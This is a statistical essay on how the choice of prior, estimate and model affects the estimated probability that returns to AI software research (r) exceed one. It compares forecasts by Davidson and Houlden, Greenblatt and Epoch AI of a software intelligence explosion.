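Statisticians call the pull of an estimate towards a prior shrinkage. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), van Zwet and Gelman justify it by the behaviour of noisy estimates, which does not require accepting anyone's personal beliefs as a prior. Even if a study is as likely to err upwards as downwards, the size of the effect it reports is too large on average, because noise pushes some estimates of small effects far from zero. The exaggeration is worse when people look only at statistically significant results, which is called the winner's curse.

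Picking out the estimates of 1.89 for language models and 3.54 for SAT solvers because their intervals lie entirely above one is a similar kind of selection. Both may be partly right, but selecting them this way makes them more likely to be too high than estimates chosen without regard to the result.

Van Zwet and Gelman propose using a collection of similar studies to decide how much to shrink an estimate. They compared 86 replication studies in psychology with 178 late-stage, placebo-controlled trials of medicines. For a result that just reaches the conventional significance level, the psychology collection implies dividing the estimated effect by 1.7, and the medical collection by only 1.15. The probability that the true effect has the opposite sign is about 9 per cent in psychology and 3 per cent in medicine, compared with 2.5 per cent under a flat prior. The same statistical result is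 therefore more trustworthy in a field where effects are often large relative to the noise.

This method makes the choice of reference class explicit. Van Zwet and Gelman argue that the rules for including studies in the collection are exactly the information that goes into the prior. If all we know about AI is that it is a technology, the relevant collection is every technology for which somebody has measured r. If we also know that it is software, the collection is narrower. A wider collection does not always give a more spread-out prior, because the extra cases may be very similar.

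The collection must also be a fair sample. Van Zwet and Gelman used replications in psychology because published effects tend to be too large. The replicated effects were on average about half the size of the originals. There is no comparable set of replications for measurements of r, and the fields with usable records are probably those that did well.

Their method centres the prior on zero because in most studies the sign of an effect depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which group counts as the comparison. This does not apply to r, because nothing similar makes r as likely to be above one as below it. The centre has to come from measured values of r, so the estimate in the worked example shrinks towards 0.32 rather than one.

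How far to shrink an estimate toward the prior mean depends on the prior's variance. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) notes that a flat prior produces no shrinkage, while a prior concentrated on one value shrinks every estimate to that value. The paper suggests estimating the variance from related studies.

### Several fields at once

A hierarchical model estimates how much the true r varies between fields and, in the same calculation, shrinks each field's estimate toward a common centre. It assumes that the true values are scattered around that centre and that each published estimate adds its own error. If the published estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the model attributes the rest of the variation to real differences between fields.

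The table applies a simple version of this method to the five software estimates by Erdil and colleagues. The calculation is rough and treats the published intervals as if they were normal in ln r. It gives a common centre at r of about 1.36 and a typical real difference of a factor of about 1.5.

| Field | Published r | Standard error of ln r | Weight on the field's own estimate | r after shrinkage |
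|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 0.51 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.63 | 31% | 1.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.33 | 63% | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.3 |
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.18 | 85% | 0.89 |

The r for SAT solvers falls the most, because it is both extreme and imprecise. The r for chess barely moves, because its standard error is small. That standard error would be larger if it allowed for errors in converting rating points to efficiency, and the r for chess would then move further up towards the centre.

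Five fields are too few to measure well how much r really varies between them. If all five had the same r, the best estimate of it would be about 1.08, and estimates this scattered would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The hierarchical model treats the fields as related but not identical, although it cannot make up for the lack of data.

### When the evidence contradicts the prior

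A normal prior for r has the weakness that it gives a measurement the same weight however surprising it is. With the prior from the worked example and a standard error of 0.44, a measured r of 5 would shrink to an estimate of 2.3. That prior gives only about a 1 in 23,000 chance that r is 5 or more, yet Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for computer chips, one of the few technologies measured over several decades.

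Van Zwet and Gelman recommend distributions that give more probability to extreme values. One option is a t distribution, which resembles the normal in the middle but falls off much more slowly. If a precise measurement lies far from the centre of such a prior, the posterior stays close to the measurement, with almost no shrinkage. They themselves use another option, a mixture of two normal distributions, one narrow and one wide. For r, the narrow part could represent typical technologies and the wide part could allow for exceptions such as chips.

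## How far does the answer depend on the prior?

With the existing evidence, the choice of prior can more than double the probability that r exceeds one. The table applies the update for normal distributions to Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 under four priors. The last column doubles the standard error to allow for structural error.

| Prior | Median r | Spread (standard deviation of ln r) | r > 1, before | r > 1, after (error 0.44) | r > 1, after (error 0.88) |
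|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide | 0.32 | 0.7 | 5% | 23% | 11% |
| Centred on one | 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| Broad | 0.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 51% | 43% |
| Half-Cauchy | 1 | 2.2 | 50% | 56% | 53% |

The bottom row is the prior that Erdil and colleagues used for software with little data. The prior centred on one stands for the view that AI resembles other software.

The estimate narrows the disagreement between the first two rows from 45 percentage points to 32, or to 41 if the error is 0.88. The broad prior moves furthest because it is so wide that the estimate gets 92 per cent of the weight when the error is 0.44. The prior centred on one barely moves because the estimate, 1.07, is close to its centre.

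The spread of a prior matters as much as its median. With a median of 0.32 and the smaller error, a spread of 0.5 gives a posterior probability of 8 per cent, a spread of 1 gives 38 per cent and a spread of 1.5 gives 47 per cent. Two people can agree on the best guess for a typical technology and still disagree about AI because one of them expects more exceptions. The prior's exact shape matters much less. With the economy-wide median and spread, a double-exponential prior, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a normal one, gives the same 23 per cent as the normal prior.

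### The choice of estimate

The next table repeats the calculation with the chess estimate and with Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, using each estimate's stated standard error in ln r and then twice that error.

| Evidence | Standard error | Economy-wide prior | Prior centred on one | Broad prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 0.83 | 0.18 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| Chess, error doubled | 0.36 | 11% | 32% | 27% |
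| Tadepalli, 1.07 | 0.44 | 23% | 55% | 51% |
| Tadepalli, error doubled | 0.88 | 11% | 52% | 43% |
| Language models, 1.89 | 0.33 | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Language models, error doubled | 0.67 | 33% | 75% | 75% |

With the stated errors, switching from the chess estimate to the language-model estimate raises the probability by about 80 points under every prior. Switching priors changes it by at most 32 points. With doubled errors, the choice of estimate and the choice of prior matter about equally. Questioning a single study's interval is therefore at least as important as choosing the right prior. Pericchi (1998) says in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* that uncertainty about the model linking data to the unknown quantity typically matters more than uncertainty about the prior.

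The figure of 1.89 also depends on a prior, because Ho and Whitfill obtained it by updating a loose prior on one growth rate. Anyone who treats it as raw evidence therefore uses that prior as well as their own. If Ho and Whitfill used the half-Cauchy prior, its direct effect on r is small. Dividing it out moves the estimate to about 1.94 and leaves the 85 per cent unchanged.

The method's assumption that steady growth is typical is harder to remove. If progress in language models has so far come from easy early gains, as Stockfish's did, a prior that gave this possibility more weight would produce a wider interval that extended further below one. This is a good reason to trust the 33 per cent estimate more than the 85 per cent one.

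### Doubt about the reference class

Someone who is unsure whether AI belongs with the whole economy or with other software can use a mixture of the two priors, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. The estimate then changes the weights as well as the probabilities within each class. The table shows the calculation for equal starting weights and a standard error of 0.44.

| Step | Economy-wide | Centred on one | Mixture |
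|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the evidence | 50% | 50% | |
| Probability that r > 1, before | 5% | 50% | 28% |
| Relative probability of measuring 1.07 | 1 | 2.9 | |
| Weight after the evidence | 26% | 74% | |
| Probability that r > 1, after | 23% | 55% | |
| Contribution to the total (weight × probability) | 6 points | 41 points | 47% |

The factor of 2.9 comes from how well each class predicts the measurement. Within a class, the true r varies around the median and the estimate adds its own error, so the measured ln r has a variance of 0.7² + 0.44², or 0.68. The measurement is 1.21 log units above the economy-wide median and only 0.07 above the other. The ratio of the two normal densities is

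exp[(1.21² − 0.07²) / (2 × 0.68)] ≈ 2.9

If the weights had stayed equal, the answer would be the average of 23 and 55 per cent, or 39 per cent. The shift in weight towards the software-like class adds eight points, which brings it to 47 per cent. With a standard error of 0.88, the measurement is only 1.8 times as probable under the software-like prior, and the mixture gives 37 per cent.

Even a small starting weight on the software-like class raises the final probability that returns exceed one. Someone who gives the class 10 per cent ends at 31 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for someone who rules it out. The starting weight has to be about 64 per cent for the final probability to reach 50 per cent.

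Evidence can make AI look more like other software and still lower the probability that r exceeds one. The chess estimate of 0.83 is about 2.3 times as probable under the prior centred on one as under the economy-wide prior, so it also shifts weight to the software-like class. But it lowers the mixture's probability that r exceeds one from 28 to 13 per cent, because a precise estimate just below one counts against r above one in both classes.

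Economists use the same procedure for competing models. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) describes averaging models with weights that the data can revise. The weights change only if the models assign different probabilities to the data, as the two classes do here.

A shortcut is to keep only the prior under which the data are most probable, a method statisticians call type-II maximum likelihood. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies this method. Here it would discard the economy-wide prior and give a probability of 55 per cent. The method makes sense when a large data set can identify the prior, but in this case it would use one estimate twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it.

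### Studies that share data

More estimates would eventually outweigh any of these priors, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. If n estimates have the same standard error, and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ (rho), their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
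| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Suppose a second study also found 1.07 with a standard error of 0.44. Under the economy-wide prior, it would raise the probability that r exceeds one from 23 to 32 per cent if its errors were independent of the first study's, but only to 24 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. An unlimited number of studies with that correlation would raise it to 26 per cent.

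About seven independent studies centred on 1.07 would bring the economy-wide prior to even odds that returns exceed one. In the formula for the posterior mean, the prior contributes −2.33 (its precision times its mean) and each study contributes 0.35, so it takes 6.7 studies to cancel the prior. If each study had a standard error of 0.88, it would take 27 studies. Studies that have correlation ρ with one another can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. If ρ were above about 0.15, no number of studies would be enough, even with the smaller standard error behind the 6.7 figure.

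The published estimates are not independent. Tadepalli compares his estimate with five others, whose central values run from 0.8 to 4. Four of the six, including his own, rest at least partly on computer vision. One of these four comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper in which Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They say that their paper and the Forethought report both draw heavily on one set of estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024.

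Nobody has measured how strongly the errors are correlated. The estimates count research effort in different ways, which lowers the correlation, but they share a rate of efficiency growth, which raises it. If the average correlation were 0.5, the six estimates together would provide less evidence than two independent ones. Most of the estimates are above one, but because their errors are correlated, this is much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

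### Arguments for and against each prior

**The economy-wide prior** avoids selecting for success. It also puts the burden of proof on the claim that AI is unusual, which is reasonable because so many technologies have slowed down. A sceptic might add that people who work on AI may favour whichever reference class makes their subject look important.

The best objection to the prior is that its spread is too narrow. With a spread of 0.7, it all but rules out the r of about 5 measured for computer chips. Widening the spread to 1.4 gives values that high a probability of 2.5 per cent. The chance that r exceeds one is then 21 per cent before we account for Tadepalli's estimate and 46 per cent after.

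Even with a median of 0.2 and a spread of 1.4, the posterior probability is 42 per cent, or 29 per cent with the error doubled. This prior allows for a sceptic who could argue that the record omits technologies that stalled, and that including them would lower the median as well as widen the spread. The 23 and 11 per cent in the first table therefore depend on more confidence that exceptions are rare than the record of other technologies supports.

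**A software-based prior** draws on work much closer to AI research, so someone who uses it does not have to explain why corn yields are relevant to AI.

The prior rests on five fields, and two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are branches of AI. The vision data also helped to produce the estimate of 1.07, so updating the prior on that estimate counts part of the evidence twice. The centre of the prior also depends on which fields are included. A hierarchical model of all five puts it at about 1.36, and with a spread of 0.7, updating on Tadepalli's estimate gives a 64 per cent probability that returns exceed one. Removing the two AI fields lowers the centre to about 1.3. Also removing SAT solvers, whose rate of progress is inferred from hardware trends, lowers it to about 0.9 and the probability to 52 per cent. A software-based prior therefore supports a probability of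 about one half or slightly more, but only if these few fields are representative.

With a broad prior, the estimate depends mostly on the data, and there is less risk of counting the data twice. Erdil and colleagues considered priors that gave less probability to extreme values, but kept the half-Cauchy to see how far a single observation could move even a very broad prior. The record of other fields also supports a wide spread. In a rough calculation, the seven cases for which Bloom and colleagues' data give an r (the US economy, chips, four crops and listed companies) have a typical value of about 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 1.2 in ln r. These are close to the median of 0.5 and the spread of 1.5 in the first table, though the sample is unbalanced because four of the seven cases are crops.

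The main weakness of a broad prior is that the answer depends almost entirely on the estimate. If Tadepalli's proxies are poor and the standard error does not allow for this, the prior does little to correct the result. A broad prior also gives weight to strange values of r, with a 6 per cent chance that r is above 5 and another 6 per cent that it is below 0.05. And it still has to be centred somewhere. The half-Cauchy and the broad prior with a median of 0.5 are both meant to assume little, but they give prior probabilities of 50 and 32 per cent that r exceeds one. After updating on the estimate, the difference nearly disappears if the standard error is 0.44, but it is still ten points if the standard error is 0.88.

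### Reporting a range

When no single prior is clearly right, an analyst can report the results of many. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In the most common version, the analyst chooses a set of priors, updates each on the same evidence, and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities.

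Across the four priors in the first table, the posterior probability that r exceeds one ranges from 23 to 56 per cent with the smaller error and from 11 to 53 per cent with the larger one. Mixtures of these priors stay inside the range, because a mixture's posterior is a weighted average of its components' posteriors. As Giacomini and colleagues explain, the claim has at least the lower probability under every prior in the set. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, counts a conclusion as robust if the range is small. By that test, the probability that r exceeds one is not robust.

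The width of the range depends on which priors the set includes. Pericchi distinguishes two ways of choosing them. An analyst can include only priors that somebody might sensibly hold, or can use what Pericchi calls "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors", where the set as a whole represents near-ignorance even if many of its members are absurd.

The next table shows the range of probabilities that r exceeds one for five sets, all updated on the estimate of 1.07.

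| Set of priors | Before the evidence | After, error 0.44 | After, error 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal priors, median 0.32 to 1, spread 0.5 to 1.5 | 1–50% | 8–56% | 3–53% |
| Economy-wide prior, with the relative weight of any value up to doubled | 3–10% | 13–38% | 6–20% |
| 90% economy-wide prior, 10% anything at all | 5–15% | 14–52% | 9–29% |
| Double-exponential priors with spread 0.7 and any median | 0–100% | 23–85% | 4–97% |
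| All priors | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

The third set is an ε-contaminated class, where ε (epsilon) is the probability that the main prior is wrong. For someone who is 90 per cent sure of the economy-wide prior, the upper limit is 52 per cent. Reaching that limit requires the other 10 per cent to sit exactly at the estimate, r = 1.07, and nobody would have chosen that prior in advance. If the 10 per cent goes to the prior centred on one, the result is 31 per cent, as in the mixture calculation. Analysts often exclude artificial priors like the one at 1.07 by requiring the added distribution to have a single peak or to be symmetric. Giacomini and colleagues also describe a method that admits only priors within a set distance of a benchmark.

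This set also shows why better evidence can widen a range. Its range covers 10 points before the evidence, 20 after the weaker version of the estimate and 38 after the stronger one. A small amount of badly placed prior probability can matter more when the estimate is more precise. Pericchi notes that ranges built around one main prior widen when the data conflict with it, and 1.07 is a surprising result under a prior with a median of 0.32.

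The double-exponential set differs because each prior can shift an estimate only by a limited amount, however far away its centre is. With the smaller error, every posterior probability falls between 23 and 85 per cent, even though the set includes priors centred on an r of a million or a millionth. With the larger error, the shift is big enough to make the range almost useless.

Learning can be impossible when the set of priors is very large. Consider every prior that gives r a 5 per cent chance of exceeding one, with no other restriction. One puts the 5 per cent at 1.07 and the rest near zero, where the measurement would be nearly impossible, so its posterior is close to 100 per cent. Another puts the 5 per cent at a million, and its posterior is close to zero. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves a general result of this kind.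 Conclusions can be stable when only a few numbers vary, such as a median and a spread, but they can be arbitrary when only a few features of the prior are fixed and the rest are left free. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, conclude that learning and robustness conflict to some degree.

For r, this is an argument against unrestricted sets, not against reporting ranges. People know more about research than a single probability. They know, for instance, that nearby values of r should have similar prior probabilities, and this alone rules out both extreme priors in the example. The first row of the table is consistent with that knowledge and is the fairest summary of the five, although its lower limit depends on a spread of 0.5, which is even harder to defend than 0.7.

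A more serious objection is that someone who reads "8 to 56 per cent" still has to decide whether to believe 15 or 50. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) argues that unless the answer is practically the same under every prior, it is unclear how the separate results relate to the analyst's own beliefs. The mixture calculation produces a single number, but the analyst has to assign weights to the priors to get it, and those weights are as debatable as the priors.

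Some conclusions hold across the whole range. Chan and colleagues say that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. If r above one were enough to cause such an explosion, even the lowest figures in the first row, 8 and 3 per cent, would support that modest claim. No figure in that row would support the claim that r very probably exceeds one.

A range of probabilities can also settle some decisions. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss if r exceeds one and do nothing otherwise. If the probability that r exceeds one is between 23 and 56 per cent, the precaution is worth buying under every prior when it costs less than 23 per cent of the loss, and under none when it costs more than 56 per cent. Between those prices, the decision depends on the prior. For such cases, Giacomini and colleagues describe a rule of choosing the action with the smallest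 expected loss under the least favourable prior. Here that means paying up to 56 per cent of the loss, as someone with the half-Cauchy prior would. The rule suits people who care most about avoiding the worst outcome, but the economy-wide prior then has no influence on the decision.

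## Why do researchers reach different probabilities?

Researchers reached the best-known probabilities for r by taking one or two growth rates, correcting them for whatever the data leave out, and then judging how sure to be of the result. They did not state a prior and apply Bayes' rule. The corrections matter more than the growth rates, and one of them works much like a prior.

### Davidson's chain of adjustments

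*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Houlden, includes a slightly revised version of a calculation Davidson first posted online. The calculation starts from the r of about 1.4 for computer vision, where they think the available data is best, and makes five corrections. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

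The last column shows how probable it would be that r exceeds one if they had left that correction out and kept the others.

| Correction | Multiply by | r afterwards | Probability that r > 1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Systems also improve after their main training run | 1.45 | 4 | 41% |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | 71% |
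| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to exploit | 0.56 | 1.7 | 84% |
| Returns fall as software matures | 0.7 | 1.2 | 74% |

With all five corrections, the median value of r is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden set bounds a factor of three above and below this, at 0.4 and 3.6, and treat every doubling of r between them as equally probable. About 58 per cent of this distribution lies above one, which they round to 60 per cent. The distribution gives no probability to values as low as the 0.32 measured for the US economy or as high as the 5 measured for computer chips.

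The first correction has the largest effect. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the gain to train a more capable system. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this is worth two doublings of the number of copies, because small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Their figure is an estimate of the exponent m, which converts capability into an equivalent number of researchers. They describe such conversions as speculative.

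They also estimate r from running costs alone, which avoids the conversion. This gives an r of 1 to 2, and they still consider it fairly likely that r exceeds one. But this estimate omits all three downward corrections in the table, which would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for an r above one therefore depends on how much extra capability is worth.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from a slower estimate of efficiency growth. Researchers have had much larger hardware to work with every few years, and each new scale offered easy gains that nobody could look for before. Those gains would stop on fixed hardware. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which excludes these gains, and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Applying the slower rate directly to the starting value would lower r from 1.4 to 0.79.

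### Is computing power counted properly?

Davidson and Houlden calculate r by multiplying λ/β by labour's share of research, which is one half because their model gives labour and computing power equal weight. Their central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β give a λ/β of 2.4 and an r of 1.2. Because r already includes labour's half share, its threshold is still one. Raising the threshold to two to account for computing power would make the same correction twice.

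It is less clear that multiplying by 0.75 is enough. The starting value of 1.4 is efficiency growth divided by growth in the number of researchers alone. With equal weights, the Jones model implies halving that ratio if the number of experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, and leaving it unchanged if the number of experiments did not grow. Davidson and Houlden think the number of the largest experiments has not grown, and their 0.75 is a compromise between the two cases. Halving the ratio instead would give a median of 0.80 and a 40 per cent probability that r exceeds one.

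### The correction that works like a prior

The last correction is the only step that uses the record of crops, medicines or whole economies. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field.

But that record does not determine the size of the step. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them, losing 0.17 with each tenfold gain. They expect three such gains by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. If the limits were 6 orders of magnitude away, r would fall to 0.85 instead, and if they were 16 away, to 1.4. Both distances are within the range they consider for software at the time of full automation.

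Davidson's earlier version multiplied the 0.17 by six instead of three. That gave a reduction of 1.02, which would have left r at about 0.7, but he judged that improvements made after training would soften the decline and used 0.5 instead. The median was 1.2 in both versions, so he seems to have set the size of this step more by judgement than by arithmetic.

An explicit prior could have moved the estimate much further. Suppose we stop at 1.7 and treat the spread of Davidson and Houlden's final distribution (0.63 in ln r) as its standard error. Combining this estimate with the economy-wide prior (median 0.32, spread 0.7) lowers the median to 0.80 and gives a 32 per cent probability that r exceeds one. Using the broad prior instead (median 0.5, spread 1.5) gives a median of 1.4 and a probability of 72 per cent. Their own probability of 58 per cent lies between these, closer to the broad prior's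 result.

A forecaster could reasonably apply both the prior from other fields and the correction, because the prior allows for the chance that today's measurement of r is wrong, while the correction allows for r falling between now and full automation. Applying both would give a lower probability than applying either one alone.

### Greenblatt's 50 per cent

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, based his estimate on language models instead. Some months before Davidson and Houlden published, he estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that a "software-only singularity", his term for a software intelligence explosion, was feasible.

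He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result 3- to 4-fold a year, and that hardware for research grows fourfold a year. He guessed that research staff, adjusted for a fall in their average quality, double each year. Doubling the number of people helps less than doubling the speed at which the same people work, so he counted this as a 1.6-fold increase. He inferred from guesses and a few poll answers that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly. That gives computing power a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

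From these figures he calculated that doubling the speed of research labour would make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power worked three times more slowly instead, his figure was 1.56. Neither number is a value of r. The threshold on this scale is two, so a small change in a guess about computing power seemed to decide the question. (Putting three into his formula actually gives about 2.0, so the 1.56 probably contains a slip.)

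A reader who reworked the figures in the replies found a more basic problem. Greenblatt had divided one year's progress by one year's growth in inputs, and the result depends on the length of the period. Over six months, the same trends give 1.87 instead of 2.3, which is on the other side of the threshold. Growth rates avoid this. In the Jones model, with progress at 3.5-fold a year,

r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

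Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6, because the hardware is fixed, gives 0.9. Greenblatt accepted the correction. The table shows how the result then changed under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Result (threshold of one) |
|---|---|
| Progress of 3.5-fold a year | 0.9 |
| Progress of fourfold a year | 0.99 |
| 3.5-fold, and each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of labour | 1.8 |
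| The same, with AI labour discounted for working in parallel | 1.3 |

Greenblatt revised his figure to 1.8 after Davidson argued that gains in capability are worth much more than Greenblatt had assumed. But Davidson's two doublings refer to copies working in parallel, and Greenblatt had already discounted the growth of human staff because parallel work is less useful. Applying the same discount to the AI researchers gives the 1.3 in the bottom row.

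Greenblatt's probability moved much less than his estimate of r. With a flat prior and a standard error as large as Tadepalli's 0.44, raising the estimate from 0.9 to 1.8 would raise the probability that r exceeds one from 41 to 91 per cent. Greenblatt's own probability rose only from about 50 to about 60 per cent, so it did not come from his formula alone. He may have had little confidence in the calculation, or doubts about the explosion that no value of r would remove.

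He stated no prior from other fields, but he thought r would probably hold up for a long time and then drop sharply near the limit, partly because of what he knew about semiconductors. He therefore deducted less than Davidson did for the years before automation. Davidson replied that nobody knows how far chips are from their own limits. Basing a prior on chips rather than on the average field can change it a lot, but they spent only a remark or two on that choice.

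The two men also weighed the quality of data against its relevance. Greenblatt admitted he was judging the rate of progress in language models by eye, while vision researchers have benchmarks and known training costs. He thought the language model evidence might make up for this by being closer to the systems in question.

### Epoch AI's verdict

Epoch AI's essay on the software estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho gives no probability. It describes returns above one in software as "very plausible" but does not treat the data as strong evidence for a software singularity. Both can be true because improving hardware contributed to past software progress, and a software singularity would have to continue without that help.

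Four of the five estimates used the half-Cauchy prior, which gives even odds that r exceeds one. The essay then puts more weight on chess than on the other fields. Suppose each field's weight is the probability that it is the right guide. A rough calculation then gives a 47 per cent chance that r exceeds one if chess gets half the weight and the other four fields share the rest equally. The chance is 66 per cent if all five fields get equal weight, and 28 per cent if chess gets four fifths.

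Epoch AI sounds more sceptical than Davidson, who gives 60 per cent, partly because it is describing the strength of the evidence and he is stating a belief. Weak evidence is enough to move someone from even odds to 60 per cent, since that takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Davidson and Epoch AI disagree more substantively about hardware. Davidson converts its past contribution into two multipliers and still uses the estimates, while Epoch AI treats it as a reason to doubt that the estimates apply at all.

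### Similar numbers for different events

Some of the published probabilities concern r alone, and others concern how far or how fast software would improve.

| Source | Probability | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | about 60% | Software progress speeds up at first after full automation (r > 1) |
| Davidson and Houlden | about 60% | More than 3 years of AI progress take less than a year |
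| Davidson and Houlden | about 20% | More than 10 years of AI progress take less than a year |
| Davidson, on computing power | 10–40% | Effective training computation rises 100,000-fold in a year, without new hardware |
| Greenblatt | about 50%, later 60% | Effective computation rises more than 500-fold above its trend |

Tadepalli's 49 per cent does not belong in the table, because it is a share of simulations.

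Davidson and Houlden's two figures of about 60 per cent agree by coincidence. The figure for three years of progress also depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, which they put at between 2- and 32-fold. By a rough calculation using their central values for the other parameters, an r of 0.9 and a 32-fold initial speed-up would produce about four years of progress in one year, even though software progress would be slowing down throughout. An r of 1.2 and a twofold initial speed-up would produce little more than one year of progress in the same time.

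This problem arose in an exchange between Davidson and Greenblatt. A reader had understood Davidson to be about half as confident as Greenblatt, and was puzzled when he seemed more confident. Davidson explained that he had been talking only about whether r exceeds one when AI first does all the research, and that even if it does, the explosion might not last long. Greenblatt's 500-fold gain, about five years of algorithmic progress, requires r to stay high for some time.

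According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue for at least several. But in their model, r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it reaches one a sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, software progress would stop accelerating after a gain of about 70-fold, or less than two orders of magnitude. The two pairs therefore disagree more about how far progress would go after it stops accelerating than about how long it would accelerate.

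### Revisions in 2026

Davidson and Houlden's paper still gave a median of 1.2 in October 2026. Greenblatt's more recent forecasts are about speed and dates. In Dwarkesh's 2026 podcast interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expects AI to match the best human experts at AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median forecast for the year after that is four or five years' worth of AI progress.

This does not reveal what Greenblatt thinks r is, because automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits him with that point. The calculator assumes that computing power keeps growing after automation, which would also help sustain the pace.

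The interview does include an argument about β. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the easy discoveries in AI will be gone by 2030, and that later progress will be as hard as frontier mathematics is today. Greenblatt answers that machine learning is a shallow field, with few deep abstractions to discover. He says researchers can usually tell when they are halfway to a goal, and most improvements can be combined without interfering with one another. If he is right, β may be small. But Patel asks why progress had to wait for so much computing power if clever researchers were all it needed. Greenblatt concedes that plentiful computing power lets researchers get results despite bugs and badly chosen settings, which is a reason to give computing power more weight and research labour less.

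Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports another change of view. Its author tentatively believed in March that AI could succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that would take people between a month and several years. This is a reason to expect automation sooner, but not to change an estimate of r.

In a later essay on what drives software progress, Epoch AI says that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion use overly conservative estimates. However, its doubts about the role of training data suggest a lower r.

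### Data, model or prior?

Replacing one input to Davidson's calculation at a time shows where the disagreements come from. Greenblatt's figures for language models, 3.5-fold progress and twice the staff each year, give a starting ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.4. These figures already include improvements made after training, so applying the correction of 1.45 would count those improvements twice. Without the correction, the calculation gives a median of 1.07 and a probability of 53 per cent, only five percentage points below Davidson and Houlden's, so using language models instead of computer vision changes the answer little.

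The chess estimate of 0.83 would give a 34 per cent probability that returns exceed one, even with every correction kept. That figure is too high, because the correction for more capable systems makes little sense for a chess engine. Epoch AI's preference for the chess data is therefore a substantial disagreement about evidence.

Changes to the model have effects at least as large. The probability drops from 58 to 27 per cent if a doubling of training efficiency is worth one doubling of researchers instead of two. It drops to 21 per cent if computing power accounts for two thirds of research output and the number of experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers. Greenblatt's reworked estimate is similarly sensitive, since the value of extra capability alone moved it from 0.9 to 1.8. In an earlier appendix, Davidson gave even odds to an at least temporary explosion from efficiency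 gains alone, and about 85 per cent to one that included capability gains. Other considerations then lowered his estimate to 65 per cent.

The prior is harder to see because nobody states one. Davidson lowers his estimate a little to bring it closer to those for other fields, Greenblatt expects r to decline as it did for chips, and Epoch AI starts from even odds. None of them starts from the view that a typical technology has an r of about 0.3 and that exceptions are rare. Someone who did, and who used Davidson's figure of 1.7, would put the probability that r exceeds one at 32 per cent. They would differ from Davidson about as much as someone who rejected his way of valuing capability would.
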